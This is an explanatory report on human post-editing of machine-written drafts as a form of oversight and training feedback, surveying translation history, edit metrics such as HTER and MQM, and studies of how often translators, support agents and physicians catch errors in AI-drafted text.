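# Human post-editing of AI drafts as oversight and as training feedback

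## What is post-editing, and in what sense is it oversight?

Post-editing means correcting a machine-written draft before anyone uses it. Translators have worked this way, on and off, since the 1950s. Employees in many other office jobs now do the same with AI drafts of customer replies, messages to patients, clinical notes and program code. Their corrections stop some errors and, if someone saves them, could also be used to train the model that wrote the draft.

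For example, a customer asks a shop when the refund for a returned coat will arrive. A language model reads the message and the order record and drafts a reply: "Your refund will arrive within 30 days." An employee remembers that the shop pays within 14 days, corrects the number and sends the reply. The customer never learns that the draft gave a different figure. The shop may not learn this either, because its software may have overwritten the draft instead of saving it with the sent version. The employee's screen could look the same in both cases.

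### Measuring a correction

ISO's *Translation services* (2017), the international standard for post-editing in translation, defines "post-edit" as "edit and correct machine translation output", work that involves three texts: the source, the machine's output and the final version. For the refund reply, the source is the customer's question and whatever determines the right answer, such as the shop's refund policy. An editor who looks only at the draft can fix its grammar but cannot check whether the 30 is correct.

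The draft and the version the person kept make up an edit pair. When the person accepts the draft unchanged, the result is an empty edit, a term from *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to train models on their users' corrections. Empty edits occur even in careful work. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) asked language specialists and researchers to bring 337 machine-translated abstracts up to the level of a French journal. The editors left 13 unchanged.

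The usual way to measure an edit is to count. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, added a fourth operation, moving a phrase to another place, and turned the count into a rate called HTER (human-targeted translation edit rate):

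$$\text{HTER} = \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{substitutions} + \text{moved phrases}}{\text{words in the post-edited text}}$$

Changing "Your refund will arrive within 30 days" to "within 14 days" replaces one word of seven, so HTER is 1/7, or about 14%. In a reply of 120 words, the same correction would give an HTER of less than 1%. Snover and colleagues count punctuation marks as words, so a final full stop would make the first figure 1/8. They also divide by the average length of separate reference translations, so that annotators can't improve a score by writing at length. An office has no reference translations, so these examples divide by the length of the text itself.

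Suppose instead that the draft had already said 14 days, and the employee, who dislikes the word "refund", had rewritten it as "The money will be with you within 14 days". That takes three substitutions and two insertions in a text of nine words, an HTER of 56%. The customer gets the same information, yet the HTER is about four times that of the correction that kept a false promise from going out.

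Snover and colleagues knew that counting edits does not capture changes in meaning. In one of their examples, two English versions of a news sentence differ by four edits in 13 words, or 31%, although they say nearly the same thing. They therefore coached annotators to change the machine's output only as far as fluency and meaning required, and had other annotators check the result. Office workers get no such coaching and edit for taste or house style as well as accuracy, so an HTER computed from their edits mixes necessary changes with optional ones. HTER also does not measure labour very well. In the studies that Koponen (2016) surveyed in *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*, post-editors differed more in time and keystrokes than in the number of changes they made.

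To measure whether editing removed errors, someone has to mark the errors in the draft and check what happened to each. Minder and colleagues sorted the outcomes into five categories. An error in the draft could be corrected, changed but still wrong, or left untouched, and correct text could be replaced by other correct text or by a new error. The catch rate is the share of the draft's errors that are corrected, and the miss rate is the share that are not. A change that turns correct text into an error is a harmful edit. Minder and colleagues also weighted errors by severity, at 0, 1, 5 or 25 points, which captures some of what a count of words misses.

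We can't determine any of this from the edit pair alone. Changing 30 days to 14 corrects an error if the shop's policy is 14 days, but it is a harmful edit if the policy changed to 30 days last month and the employee hasn't heard.

### What kind of check it is

Post-editing differs from other ways of having people review a model's output. A supervisor who can only approve or reject the refund reply can stop the incorrect 30-day figure from going out, but the customer still has no answer and nobody has recorded that the correct figure is 14. A thumbs-down button records an opinion, often after the reply has been sent. Paid annotators, whose judgements developers use to train models, typically compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one, and neither response has to reach a customer. Misra and colleagues emphasise that users, by contrast, edit because they need the result.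 They infer that these edits will be of reasonable quality, whereas annotators' labels usually need a quality check.

The inference is reasonable up to a point, but an employee also has an interest in finishing the task. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that users may only partly improve a response. When a person makes no edits, post-editing amounts to approval, regardless of what they read beforehand.

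Post-editing is a form of oversight because a person with the authority to change the draft reads it before it has any effect. The wrong date in the refund reply harmed nobody because the editor fixed it with two keystrokes before the reply was sent. An audit a month later could have found the same error, but by then the customer would have planned around the wrong date.

The weaknesses come from the same position, because the employee's main task is to answer customers and checking the draft is only part of that. Translation guidelines at least partly define how much checking is enough. ISO distinguishes full post-editing, which should produce a text comparable to a human translation, from light post-editing, which should produce a merely comprehensible one. It treats revision, the examination of a translation against its source, as a separate activity. Koponen describes similar guidelines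 from TAUS, a translation industry organisation, which require the editor to make sure, even at the lower "good enough" level, that the meaning is right and that nothing has been added or left out.

ISO is revising its standard. Crossley's *ISO 18587*, an article for the Association of Translation Companies, reports that the revisers wanted to use the term "non-human translation" to include generative AI, and that the customer's specifications will guide the level of editing. The German standards body DIN's edition of the draft, *Translation services* (2026), has the new term in its title, and the public could comment on it until 11 November 2026. Its published contents list includes sections on large language models and on feedback. But the draft still concerns translation, and an employee who corrects refund replies may have no written standard, only their own sense of what is good enough.

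The employee also files no report, whereas a safety inspector who finds a worn brake writes it up, which can lead to a change at the factory. Overwriting a wrong date erases the evidence that the model gets refund dates wrong. A later draft can contain the same 30 days, and its editor may fail to correct it, perhaps because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it.

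### Four degrees of recording

How much an organisation can learn from its editors depends on what it keeps. The possibilities fall into four degrees.

| Degree | What the organisation keeps | What it can find out about the refund reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing, once the reply has gone |
| 2 | The final text | The customer received "14 days"; nobody can tell whether the model or the employee wrote it |
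| 3 | The edit pair | Someone replaced 30 with 14, for unknown reasons |
| 4 | The edit pair with a reason, which someone analyses | The employee was applying the refund policy, and similar edits point to a fault in the drafts |

Moving from the second degree to the third mostly takes storage, plus whatever permission the customer's data requires. The fourth takes labour, because the employee has to give a reason while the next customer waits, and somebody has to read the reasons. If nobody reads them, the shop learns about as much as it would from the edit pairs alone. Empty edits are a problem even for an organisation that keeps every pair, because a draft that a careful reader found correct and a draft that nobody read produce identical records.

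### Where the practice comes from

Translation reached the fourth degree early. O'Brien, Simard and Specia (2012), in *Post-Editing Technology and Practice*, call post-editing possibly the oldest form of human-machine cooperation in translation. *Looking back to 1952* (Hutchins, 1997) reports that in early 1950, before any computer had translated anything, Erwin Reifler, a specialist in Chinese at the University of Washington, proposed using human editors both before and after the machine. Reifler expected the machine to translate word for word and list every possible meaning, and he thought choosing among them would be an intolerable burden for the post-editor alone.

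Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who organised the first conference on machine translation at MIT in 1952, was more hopeful. He gave a paper there called "MT with post-editor" and believed that the editor need not understand the source language. Yet he also saw a danger: the editor would notice gibberish, but some translations would "make sense but the wrong sense", and the editor could not detect those. One dictionary scheme he considered could have turned the German for "there is a doll" into "she is a doll". The 30 days in the refund reply is an error of this type, since nothing in the sentence looks wrong. Looking back after 45 years, Hutchins judged that the danger had been smaller in practice than people imagined, but added that good post-editing requires the ability to check the original.

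The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, then built a research method on post-editing, which Edmundson and Hays (1958) describe in *Research Methodology for Machine Translation*. An IBM 704 computer printed a rough English version of Russian physics and mathematics articles, with alternative English equivalents beside the words. The post-editor used codes to select a better equivalent by number, add a new one, mark an idiom, or correct endings and word order. The researchers counted which equivalents the editors preferred and reordered the glossary to match. In the next round, they told editors to accept the first equivalent as often as possible, and they deleted alternatives that nobody then chose. Their colleague K. E. Harper used the first round of edits to classify nouns in a way that made the translation of prepositions more accurate.

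Harper, Hays and Scott (1959), in *Studies in machine translation-8*, set out the editors' coding tasks in a manual. These editors worked for the program, and the English text served mainly as data, which is nearly the reverse of the employee's situation at the shop. But the editors were told to accept the first equivalent where they could, so an accepted word didn't show that they thought it the best one. This flaw in the data matters for any later use of edits.

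The early commercial results were poor. *Translation Versus Postediting of Machine Translation*, an appendix to the 1966 report of the US government advisory committee ALPAC, describes a test in which 23 translators each translated one passage of a Russian book on cybernetics and post-edited a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute on both tasks. Post-editing slowed the four fastest translators from 16.3 words a minute to 10.4 and sped up the four slowest from 5.3 to 8.5. Most found post-editing tedious. Only one said they seldom had to look at the original, and eight said they almost had to translate it themselves, which is hard to reconcile with Bar-Hillel's editor who knows no Russian. The sample was small and the output was very poor by present standards, so we can learn little from these speeds about today's drafts.

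American funding for machine translation largely ended, partly because of the ALPAC report, but Koponen traces post-editing through the European Union and the Pan-American Health Organization from the 1970s onwards. HTER came in 2006 from a US research programme that needed a way to score translation systems. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites European Language Industry Survey figures showing that more than 30% of professional translation businesses used machine translation in 2023 and more than 50% in 2025. In an earlier survey that Koponen cites, 38% of the respondents who used machine translation always post-edited the output and 30% never did.

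### How an edit could teach a model

RAND's researchers improved their program by changing its glossary and rules. Developers of language models instead adjust the model's internal numbers, and they commonly use human material to do so in two ways. In training on examples, they give the model an input with a good response and make that response more probable. In training on preferences, they use a preference pair, two responses to the same input with one marked as better, and make the better one more probable relative to the other. Misra and colleagues point out that a single edit pair can serve both purposes, because the edited text is an example and, together with the draft, forms a preference pair, even though nobody asked the user to compare them. They add a third use, which is to train the model to keep the edit distance low. For the refund reply, the example is a sentence with 14 in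 it and the preference is 14 over 30, but the edit distance is a single edit, a fifth of the distance for the restyling that changed no fact. If the employee had sent the 30 days unread, the empty edit would have supplied no preference, an edit distance of zero, and an example containing the error.

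## How many errors do translators catch?

To count missed errors, translation researchers compare the source, the machine's draft and the final text sentence by sentence. Annotators mark the errors in the draft and the final text and label each by type, such as an omission or a wrong technical term. They also sort what the editor did at each point into Minder and colleagues' five outcomes, three of which leave an error in the final text.

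The annotators then weigh each error. A neutral one, worth 0 points, is a wording that someone could improve but that isn't wrong. A minor error costs 1 point and barely affects the reader, while a major error, at 5 points, gets in the way of understanding. A critical error costs 25 points because it makes the content false or unusable. These weights come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used framework for marking translation errors, and Minder and colleagues turn them into a score:

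$$\text{quality score} = 100 - 100 \times \frac{\text{severity points}}{\text{words in the source text}}$$

In one 147-word abstract, for example, the annotators found 16 minor errors and 5 major ones. These add up to 41 penalty points, or 27.9 per 100 words, which gives a score of 72.1. A single critical error would have lowered the score by another 17. The weights are a convention, and a few severe errors can dominate the score of a small sample, so the error counts are worth reading alongside the scores.

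A simpler scheme called MTPEAS, which Minder and colleagues also describe, classifies each change only by its effect on quality and ignores its linguistic type. That would be enough for an organisation that wants to know whether its editors catch errors, but the linguistic types matter more to whoever has to improve the drafts.

### Subject experts and translators

Minder and colleagues used three commercial systems, DeepL, Systran and eTranslation, to translate English abstracts of language technology papers into French. Sixteen researchers in the field edited some of the drafts, as did four people from a mixed group of translators, linguists, and students and professors of a master's programme in translation. The editors didn't know which system had produced a draft and were told not to use machine translation themselves. Annotators then examined the 24 drafts that both groups had edited.

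| What the editor did | Subject experts | Translator group |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected an error | 255 | 194 |
| Changed an error, but the text was still wrong | 30 | 33 |
| Left an error untouched | 68 | 131 |
| **Errors in the drafts** | **353** | **358** |
| Replaced correct text with other correct text | 99 | 49 |
| Replaced correct text with an error | 33 | 26 |
| **Errors in the final texts** | **131** | **190** |

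The experts left 68 of 353 draft errors untouched (19%), and the translator group left 131 of 358 (37%). The totals differ slightly, presumably because the annotators labelled each post-edit separately. If we also count errors that an editor changed without fixing as missed, the experts caught 72% of the errors and the translator group caught 54%.

The experts also edited more heavily. Across the whole collection, their average HTER ranged from 14% on DeepL's drafts to 24% on eTranslation's, compared with 7% to 11% for the translator group. Minder and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: people with translation training learn to make only necessary changes, or the translator group lacked the specialist knowledge to see what was wrong. The counts partly support both. The translator group made half as many optional changes, which may reflect restraint, but that doesn't explain why they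 left nearly twice as many errors.

This does not show that subject experts are generally better editors. Minder and colleagues encouraged them to edit their own papers, and an author knows what a sentence should mean before reading the translation. Experts who edit other people's work may do worse than their 19%. Four people are also too few to represent translators, especially when some may have been students or teachers. All the critical errors in the final texts came from one post-edit by one of these four. This affects the group's quality score more than its miss rate, because the miss rate counts every error once.

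Both groups made the texts much better. The average score rose from 61.7 for the drafts to 77.9 for the translator group's versions and 87.2 for the experts'. The experts introduced 33 new errors and the translator group 26, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the experts also made more changes. In both groups, about one change in twelve made the text worse.

Automatic scoring would have hidden most of the improvement. Editing raised scores on COMET, a neural network that estimates translation quality, by less than one point in either group. However, COMET scored the whole collection, while the annotators assessed only 24 texts. An organisation that relied on such a score could easily conclude that its editors contribute nothing.

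### Which errors survive

Wrong technical terms were the main problem in these drafts, and editors removed most of them. The drafts had between 4.5 and 8.1 terminology errors per text, depending on the system. After editing, the experts' texts had 1.6 and the translator group's had 2.6. Incorrect terms were still the experts' most frequent type of error and the translator group's second most frequent. The linguists who post-edited the texts in *LangMark* (2025), a multilingual dataset of corrected translations, were told to "pay special attention to terminology" because a general system may not follow the client's approved terms.

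The translator group's most frequent errors were in complex noun phrases. English can string nouns and adjectives together without showing which word modifies which. "Specialised text translation" might mean the translation of specialised texts or a specialised way of translating texts, and someone translating it into French has to choose. Someone who doesn't know the field may find either version plausible. Distortions, which change the meaning of the source, were also among the five most frequent errors in both groups.

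Omissions were the experts' third most frequent error, but they were not among the ten most frequent for any of the three systems or for the translators. The experts probably cut some content themselves, perhaps because they felt free to shorten their own abstracts. If so, anyone who examined only the final texts would wrongly attribute these omissions to the machine.

In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had professional translators edit medical abstracts and social media posts that NLLB, an open translation model, had translated from English into Italian and Dutch. Nearly all the translators had more than two years' experience. Six of them, three for each language, edited plain text, while 18 others saw highlights on likely errors. On average, the three Italian translators without highlights reduced major errors in an annotated sample from 55 to 19, and the three Dutch translators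 from 39 to 24. Minor errors fell much less, from 95 to 79 in Italian and from 95 to 77 in Dutch. These figures are net of new errors the editors introduced.

Post-editing reduced major mistranslations by a smaller share than other major errors. They fell from 21 to 10 in Italian (about half) and from 25 to 18 in Dutch (about a quarter), while all other major errors together fell by about three quarters in Italian and more than half in Dutch. The edited Dutch texts still had 24 major errors, 18 of them mistranslations. The drafts had too few major omissions, two in Italian and three in Dutch, to tell how well these editors catch them.

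Sarti and colleagues had also planted 13 critical errors in the drafts. This makes the catch rate easier to interpret, since nobody has to argue afterwards about whether the draft was wrong. The results for the six translators who worked without highlights were:

| Planted error | Translators who caught it, out of six |
|---|---|
| Added content | 6 |
| Title translated too literally | 5 |
| Wrong number | 4 |
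| Verb with the opposite meaning | 4 |
| Wrong term | 4 |
| Negation removed | 3 |
| Wrong name | 3 |
| Name translated literally | 3 |
| Two numbers swapped | 1 |
| Wrong acronym (four cases) | 1, 0, 0 and 0 |

Together the translators caught 34 of the 78 errors, or 44%. Half of them missed a removed "not", even though they were editing the text for a study and had the English original in the next column. They caught wrong acronyms least often, probably because a sentence with the wrong acronym reads as well as one with the right one. To find the error, the editor has to compare the letters with the source. This is close to the danger Bar-Hillel described in 1952, except that these editors could read the source.

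Thirteen errors and six people are too few to estimate a catch rate precisely, and artificial errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a system makes itself. The editing software also had no glossary or spellchecker. Still, it is plausible that editors are better at noticing text that looks odd than errors that read normally.

An experiment at Google supports the same conclusion. Liu, Riley and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human-Only*, gave professional post-editors German translations from several sources, including GPT-4, a mid-ranked commercial system and human translators. The editors changed 68% of the segments in GPT-4's drafts but only 35% of the segments in a set of human translations, even though the human translations had more errors by MQM score. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors in the human text were easy to overlook because its patterns were familiar, while the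 unfamiliar patterns of machine text made errors stand out. If they are right, a model that writes more like a person will produce errors that are harder to catch, even if there are fewer of them.

Editing also removed a smaller share of the major errors when the draft was better. It reduced them by 41% in the mid-ranked system's drafts but by only 4% in GPT-4's. Editors still raised the share of error-free segments in GPT-4's drafts from 34% to 46%, but evidently mostly by removing minor errors. The major errors in a good draft may be mainly ones that an editor can't easily see.

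### Comparison with translation from scratch

Post-editing can produce better translations than working from scratch even when editors miss many errors, because people who translate from scratch also make errors. In the Google experiment, GPT-4's German drafts averaged 3.30 error points per segment before editing and 2.98 after. A new translation that professionals made from scratch averaged 3.79. From Chinese into English, where a different system was the best available, the edited drafts averaged 1.87 points and the new human translation 2.05. The edited drafts were significantly better than the new translations in both languages.

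However, Liu and colleagues also scored an older set of human translations of the same texts. It scored 2.80 points in German, slightly better than the edited drafts, and 5.63 in English, far worse than anything else they tested. So whether post-editing beats translating from scratch depends on who does the translating.

Literary translation gives the opposite result. For *Creativity Bias*, Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026) hired experienced literary translators, who had each translated at least a dozen novels, to work on poems, short stories and thrillers. Working from English or Russian into Dutch, and from English into Catalan, they translated half of their texts from scratch and post-edited GPT-4o's drafts of the other half. The researchers had tried different systems and prompts to get good drafts. Post-edited texts had significantly fewer errors than the raw drafts (p =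 0.004), but translations from scratch had significantly fewer still (p = 0.011). The texts were only about 150 words long, and the translators marked errors in each other's work, so they were not independent judges.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. An expert literary translator has higher standards than the average translator of a test set, and settling for the first adequate wording probably does more harm in a poem. The Google comparison is likely more relevant to routine office text, although it covered translation rather than customer service.

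### Anchoring

Editors may miss some errors because the draft influences their thinking. In anchoring, the final text stays closer to the draft's wording than it would if the editor had translated from scratch. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared post-edited and from-scratch translations in five translation directions, and described the language of post-edited texts as an exaggerated form of the language typical of translations. Toral argued that the machine's output primes the translator and so leaves traces in the final text.

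Liu and colleagues compared each edited text with its own draft using BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, on a scale up to 100. The edited German versions scored 81 against GPT-4's drafts and 70 against the mid-ranked system's. Edited machine drafts also resembled each other more than they resembled texts that began as human translations. This is weak evidence that editors are biased toward keeping the draft, because a perfect editor would also leave most of a good draft unchanged.

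Places where a good translator would want to depart from the literal wording are more informative. Gerrits and colleagues identified 188 of these in their texts, including metaphors, idioms and wordplay. Translators working from scratch found a non-literal solution, which the researchers call a creative shift, in 103 of them, compared with 66 for post-editors and 35 for the raw drafts. The difference between post-editing and translation from scratch was not significant when the researchers tested it text by text (p = 0.11), but it was significant on a combined score that also penalises errors.

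In one example, a character "had emerged" from her book in the English source. GPT-4o's Catalan draft meant "had come out", which the post-editor changed to the Catalan for "had emerged". The translator who worked from scratch wrote that she had lifted her head. The post-editor's change would count towards HTER, but it kept the image that the draft had taken over from English.

In *Metaphors in Literary Post-Editing* (Dorst, Nas and Zeven, 2026), six early-career translators corrected Dutch drafts of three excerpts from a spy novel. Google Translate, DeepL and ChatGPT had produced the drafts. The excerpts contained 69 metaphors, and each editor changed between 25 and 41 of them. In interviews, the editors said they could not "unsee" the machine's solution. They suspected that a phrase was wrong but struggled to think of what they would have written themselves. One said it was hard to find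 correct Dutch for an idiom "because I had already been primed". Another kept a literal rendering of "breaking cyphers" that uses the wrong Dutch verb and a noun that doesn't exist in Dutch.

These interviews suggest that anchoring can affect accuracy as well as style. An editor who notices a problem but can't think of wording different from the draft's may leave the error in place or replace it with another poor solution. In a count like that of Minder and colleagues, this would look the same as not noticing the problem. Still, we can't determine how often this happens from six people's accounts of their own thinking.

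Some evidence points the other way. In *Extending CREAMT*, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) had four professional literary translators work on excerpts from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, from English into Italian. Edited GPT-4 drafts had practically the same share of creative shifts as translations from scratch (0.32 and 0.30), while edited GPT-3.5 drafts had a lower share (0.24). Castaldo and colleagues noticed that when a system failed to translate one of Atwood's invented words, the translator had to invent one too, so an obviously bad draft could make the result more creative. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) reports that post-edited versions generally contained more emotional vocabulary than the raw machine translations, which brought them closer to the human version.

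The amount of editing may explain some of the disagreement. The translators in the Atwood experiment had an HTER of 54% on GPT-4's drafts, several times that of either group in the French study. People who rewrite half of a text have more chances to depart from its wording. An employee who changes one number in a refund reply almost inevitably stays close to the draft, so the question becomes whether they would have chosen the same facts without it.

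### Pay and time

Clients usually pay less for post-editing than for translation. Liu and colleagues, following what they call the industry standard, assume it costs about 60% as much. Some editors whom Dorst and colleagues interviewed said they adjust their work to the fee. One normally leaves acceptable output alone and delivers a translation that is "just okay". Another said that for lower pay they would "only focus on the vocabulary" and let someone else do the full edit.

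This is what two people said about their habits, and nobody measured the resulting errors. Dorst and colleagues can't say whether their editors kept a bad metaphor because they missed it, had no better idea, thought the pay didn't justify the effort, or expected readers to like it. Low pay also can't explain all the errors, because Gerrits and colleagues paid their translators the full rate for post-editing, and the edited texts still had more errors than the translations from scratch.

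The time that editing saves depends on the draft. In the Atwood experiment, translating from scratch took 116 minutes in total. Editing GPT-4's drafts took 64 minutes, but editing GPT-3.5's took 120, even though those drafts needed slightly fewer edits. A client who sets a lower fee or a shorter deadline in advance doesn't know whether the draft will save enough time to justify it, and if it doesn't, the editor has a reason to check less.

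Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast translators worked and how much their edits improved the text. But they compared naturally faster and slower translators and did not vary the deadlines, so their result doesn't show what happens when a careful editor has to hurry.

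## What do workers fix and miss in AI-drafted messages and clinical notes?

Unlike a translator, an employee who checks an AI-drafted reply to a customer or patient often has no source text to compare it with. The right answer may be in an order record, a company policy or test results, or the employee may have to know it already. This makes errors harder to catch. It also makes them harder to count, because researchers first have to establish the correct answer.

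### Suggestions in customer chats

On Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, customers first talk to a chatbot, which passes the cases it can't resolve to a human agent. A message box then shows the agent two lines written by a language model. One diagnoses the problem, for example that the customer is asking about the status of an exchange, and the other proposes a next step, such as speeding up the exchange. The agent can send a line with one click, copy it into the chat and edit it, or ignore it, and the customer sees only what the agent sends.

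*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often Alibaba agents sent an AI assistant's suggestions unchanged and how often they edited them first. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents with less than a year in the job, while 3,045 similar agents worked without it. Averaged over agents and days, those with the assistant sent a suggestion unchanged in 21.9% of their chats and edited one before sending it in 7.0%. The share of chats with an unchanged suggestion rose steadily over the four weeks, while the share with an edited one stayed about level.

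In the remaining chats, agents used no suggestion. Some presumably caught an error by reading a wrong diagnosis and rejecting it. Others may never have looked at the suggestions, and the usage data count both cases as non-use.

About 18% of the agents never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat. Agents whose customer ratings before the experiment were in the bottom fifth used it in 39% of their chats, compared with 18% for those in the top fifth. So, judging by their ratings, the agents who relied on the drafts most were probably not the ones best able to correct them.

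Ni and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond of technical support for small businesses. A US software company gave its support agents a GPT-based assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The agents got access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. The most skilled fifth were no faster, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

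Those agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average. Agents with more than a year in the job started at 30% and those with less than three months at 37%, but after five months the groups had converged. However, a suggestion counted as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. For the refund reply, an agent who changed "within 30 days" to "within 14 days" would presumably be counted as following the suggestion, and so would one who sent the draft unread. We can therefore learn from such a figure how much agents relied on the drafts, but almost nothing about what they corrected.

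Neither study counted the wrong statements that reached customers. The closest measure at Alibaba is the share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days. Access to the assistant had no significant effect on that share, although average ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. This is mildly reassuring, because frequent wrong answers would probably have brought more customers back. But a customer wrongly told that a refund will arrive within 30 days has no reason to complain within three, and may even give the agent a good rating.

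The most highly rated agents did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contacts rose by 0.9 percentage points. They also spent more time in other chats and answered more slowly. Ni and colleagues find little support for the idea that these agents did worse because they sent bad drafts. They used fewer suggestions than the other agents, and the assistant's diagnoses matched their own records of the problem about as often as they did for the others.

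The assistant also led customers to send shorter messages, fewer pictures and more brief confirmations. Perhaps the diagnosis was usually right and they had nothing to add, but when it was wrong, the agent had less information to check it against.

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that counts the errors in AI-drafted customer service replies and tracks which ones reach the customer. The closest measurements come from medicine, where clinicians can judge whether a reply is dangerous. Doctors have more training than most customer service agents and their mistakes do more harm, so the rates at which they catch errors don't apply directly to customer service.

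### Four flawed replies

Many health systems let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and a language model can draft the reply. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice errors in these drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary of the study, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of them, and each of the four was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians.

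Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 physicians dealt with that last error, and only one caught all four.

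The catch rate of one third is somewhat lower than the 44% of planted critical errors that translators caught in Sarti and colleagues' study, but the translators had a source text to compare with. A physician reading the reply about the stomach virus had to notice that a different illness would explain the symptoms better, and nothing in the draft's wording would have pointed to it.

Medical Economics reports that between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited each flawed draft and left the error in. An edit therefore doesn't prove that someone checked the draft. Someone who only shortens a greeting still produces an edit pair, and an organisation that only counts changes would record the reply as corrected.

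Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said that they trusted the drafts, 75% that the drafts were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. All but one of them had just sent at least one reply containing an error. Staff could therefore tell their organisation that the drafts are good enough even while sending out serious errors.

The study was small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 43% to 82%, and four drafts can't represent all the ways a reply can go wrong. The patients were fictitious, so the physicians may have been less careful than they would be with people they know. Biro and colleagues suspect that the many correct drafts made the physicians less vigilant. The result is still hard to dismiss, because most of the physicians missed each error, including the two that could have delayed urgent treatment.

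### Which drafts clinicians use, and what they change

Clinicians don't use most of the drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), Mandal and colleagues analysed the audit logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that staff used 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, after the health system refined its instructions to the model.

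The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received one, so staff saw many drafts that nobody needed. Possible reasons for the low use include the mental effort of reviewing this constant stream and a poor fit with how clinicians work, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Replies still went out 6.76% faster with the drafts, although staff needed slightly more steps to handle a message.

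Preferences also differed by job, with physicians preferring shorter drafts and clinical support staff preferring more empathetic ones. The two groups could therefore edit the same draft differently even when its medical content was right.

The New York system's results were typical. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In live pilots, few clinicians adopted the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. Measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt less burdened. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies.

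This near-universal editing can be reconciled with the simulation, in which more than a third of the physicians sent dangerous drafts untouched, if clinicians edit mostly for length and for details about the patient. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes an exchange in which the draft took 103 words to discuss an improved knee, a painful elbow and pending test results, and the physician sent a 59-word message. In another exchange, the physician kept the draft's first paragraph unchanged and added information about the patient to the second.

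The 103-word draft also ended with a notice that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" a named person. The software added this notice before anyone had reviewed the draft. A physician who sent the draft unread would have passed on any errors in it and falsely told the patient that someone had reviewed and edited it.

Clinicians may judge how much editing a draft needs more by its completeness and empathy than by its correctness. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compares drafts from Epic, whose health record software many US hospitals use, with drafts from two models that a hospital manages itself. Clinicians who rated the replies to 51 messages thought the hospital's models wrote better drafts that would need less editing. The drafts differed most in completeness and empathy and less in correctness.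 The sample was small, and the clinicians estimated the editing effort from reading the drafts. But if clinicians in general judge drafts by completeness and empathy, they may give little scrutiny to a complete, empathetic draft that contains a wrong dose.

### Estimating the work of editing

A much larger study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), tried to estimate how much clinicians would have to change. The researchers collected 146,000 patient messages with replies from clinicians at a large rural US health system. They trained models on 144,000 of these conversations and drew their test messages from the other 2,000. They then had models answer the test messages and compared each draft with a clinician's own reply to the same message; no clinician edited the drafts.

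To do this, they split the clinician's reply into sentences and had a language model look for matching content in the draft. A sentence without a match is something the clinician would have to add, and whatever is left over in the draft is something the clinician would have to delete. This gives two shares, which the researchers combine into one score:

$$\text{edit-F1} = \frac{2 \times P \times R}{P + R}$$

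Here *P* (precision) is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and *R* (recall) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. Suppose a draft makes eight statements, the clinician's reply makes four, and two statements appear in both. Then *P* is 2/8 = 0.25 and *R* is 2/4 = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.33. A perfect draft would score 1.

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.26 when its instructions listed the themes that clinicians' replies cover. Its precision was 0.20 and its recall 0.43, so turning its draft into the clinician's own reply would require deleting about four fifths of the draft and writing more than half of the reply. A much smaller model scored 0.25 after training on preference pairs the researchers built from those themes. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25%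 to 26%.

Clinicians would have had to edit a colleague's reply about as much as the best model's draft. Three clinicians answered the same 40 messages, and when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the average score was 0.24. Most of the estimated editing must therefore reflect differences in judgement, style and views on what patients should hear, since the clinicians are unlikely to have got three quarters of the content wrong.

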